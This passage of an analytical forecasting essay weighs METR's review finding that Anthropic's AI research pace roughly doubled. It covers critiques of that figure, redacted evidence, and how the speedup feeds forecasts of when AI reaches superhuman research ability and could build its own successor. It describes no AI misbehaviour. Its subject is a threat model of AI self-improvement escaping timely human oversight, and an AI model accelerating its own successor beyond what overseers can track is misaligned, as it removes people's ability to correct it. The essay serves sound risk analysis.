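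The philosopher Toby Ord has made the strongest criticism that Rodriguez found. He notes that Mythos came from a much bigger training run, and that such runs usually bring a one-off jump in ability. Allowing for that jump, he reads the scores as showing progress at only about 1.4 times the old rate, rather than 1.9. At the old rate, the progress made in a year would have taken about 17 months on Ord's reading and nearly 23 on the other, so the jump would have to account for only about six months of progress.

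Mowshowitz accepts that scores from public models alone could fit a single jump at Mythos with no change in the trend, but he thinks the newer internal models rule this out because they kept up the faster pace after the jump. Shlegeris replies instead that the scores were never METR's main reason, only the part that Anthropic left unredacted. METR confirms that the redacted evidence made it take the twofold figure more seriously. This may be right, but critics would have to drop an argument about the visible scores because of evidence they cannot examine.

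Anthropic's acceleration looks smaller when its models are compared with other companies' models instead of its own earlier ones. METR suggests that Anthropic may have been catching up, or that it may have tuned its models less closely to the tests than its rivals did. Tadepalli tried to check the result with public data, expecting to cast doubt on it, but ended up convinced. He still estimates that AI accounts for less than half of the acceleration.

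So there are two disputes, one about how much faster progress has become and one about how much of the change AI caused. Both affect the number that goes into the filter. If the causes multiply, as in the conversion above, the speedup due to AI is:

| Overall pace compared with before | If AI caused 80% of the change | If AI caused 50% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.3 times (METR's low figure) | 1.2 | 1.1 |
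| 1.4 times (Ord) | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| 2 times (METR's central figure) | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| 3 times (METR's high figure) | 2.4 | 1.7 |

With 1.3 instead of 1.7, the best match among the ten invented runs would be run 6, which reaches a SAR in October 2029. Greenblatt's old forecast would also be roughly right. A filtered forecast that uses only 1.7 therefore leaves out much of METR's own uncertainty. A better forecast would weight the runs across the whole table.

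### What one company's data can support

METR's evidence is strongest for the narrow claim that Anthropic's models have been improving faster at tasks that are easy to grade, and weaker for messier work. Infobae notes METR's warning that the index may exaggerate the real improvement, and that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually low. If the earlier rate was 25% below normal, the 1.9 would shrink to about 1.4. METR also says that the index has sometimes understated growth in real-world effects, and that some growth rates have recently increased again. Rodriguez gives the example of mathematics, where growth in test scores has not sped up much even though AI has begun to solve famous problems.

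Anthropic's measured speed-up is weaker evidence about the industry than about Anthropic itself. If Anthropic sped up partly by catching up with rivals, that part will fade once there is nobody ahead to learn from, and the most advanced AI in the world has sped up by less. Takeoff forecasts depend on the pace of the leading systems, so they also need similar measurements from OpenAI and Google.

The assessment has one advantage over a company's account of itself because METR could compare what Anthropic said in public with what it wrote in private. Anthropic has a threshold at which AI makes two years of progress happen in one, and its public risk report in August put the speedup below that. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that in the private version Anthropic also considered it plausible that the factor exceeded two, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of its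 leading indicators. KSL quotes METR's conclusion that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. An interval of 1.5 to 2.8 is too wide to distinguish 1.97 from 2, so the public wording conveyed more confidence than the numbers supported.

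A reader who cannot see the evidence can still use the report by allowing for the chance that it is wrong. Suppose that if METR is right, a SAR before 2028 has a 75% chance, and that if METR is badly mistaken, the reader's earlier 30% still stands. A reader who trusts METR's judgement at 80% arrives at

0.8 × 75% + 0.2 × 30% = 66%

At 50% trust, the forecast is about 53%. Either way, it moves far from 30%, so secrecy justifies stopping short of 75% but not ignoring the report.

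### After the report

On 5 November, McCandlish promised that in the coming weeks Anthropic would publish its own analysis of its pace, including where it stands against its safety policy. The analysis could help outsiders most by giving the evidence for AI's share of the acceleration, which METR could not publish. Rodriguez reports that Anthropic has since said it has crossed its threshold, in a filing for its stock-market listing that cites both its present pace and what it expects from its next models. If so, the dispute over 1.97 no longer matters for the policy. The filing would add less to a forecast, because it came from the same company and probably rests on much of the same data.

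On 30 November, Amodei announced a delay to Anthropic's next pre-training run. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, he writes in his essay that AI cannot yet build its own successor but may be able to soon. The article adds that Anthropic had told investors in October about a delay of more than a month, and that nobody outside the company can verify either the original date or the new one.

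The delay will make the next measurement harder to interpret. If Anthropic's scores rise more slowly in early 2027, the cause could be either the delay or a bottleneck that METR missed. A forecaster who keeps only the runs that match the slower scores, without including the delay in each run, would discard fast runs that are still possible. To correct for the delay, the forecaster would need Anthropic to disclose how long it lasted and how much research continued during it.

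We can also check the forecasts as their dates pass. Half of the runs behind the filtered model's earliest date have a SAR by February 2027. If there is still no SAR when March begins, those runs are wrong, and the median of the rest is later. But Anthropic's most capable models in 2026 were unreleased, so outsiders may not know for some months whether a SAR exists.
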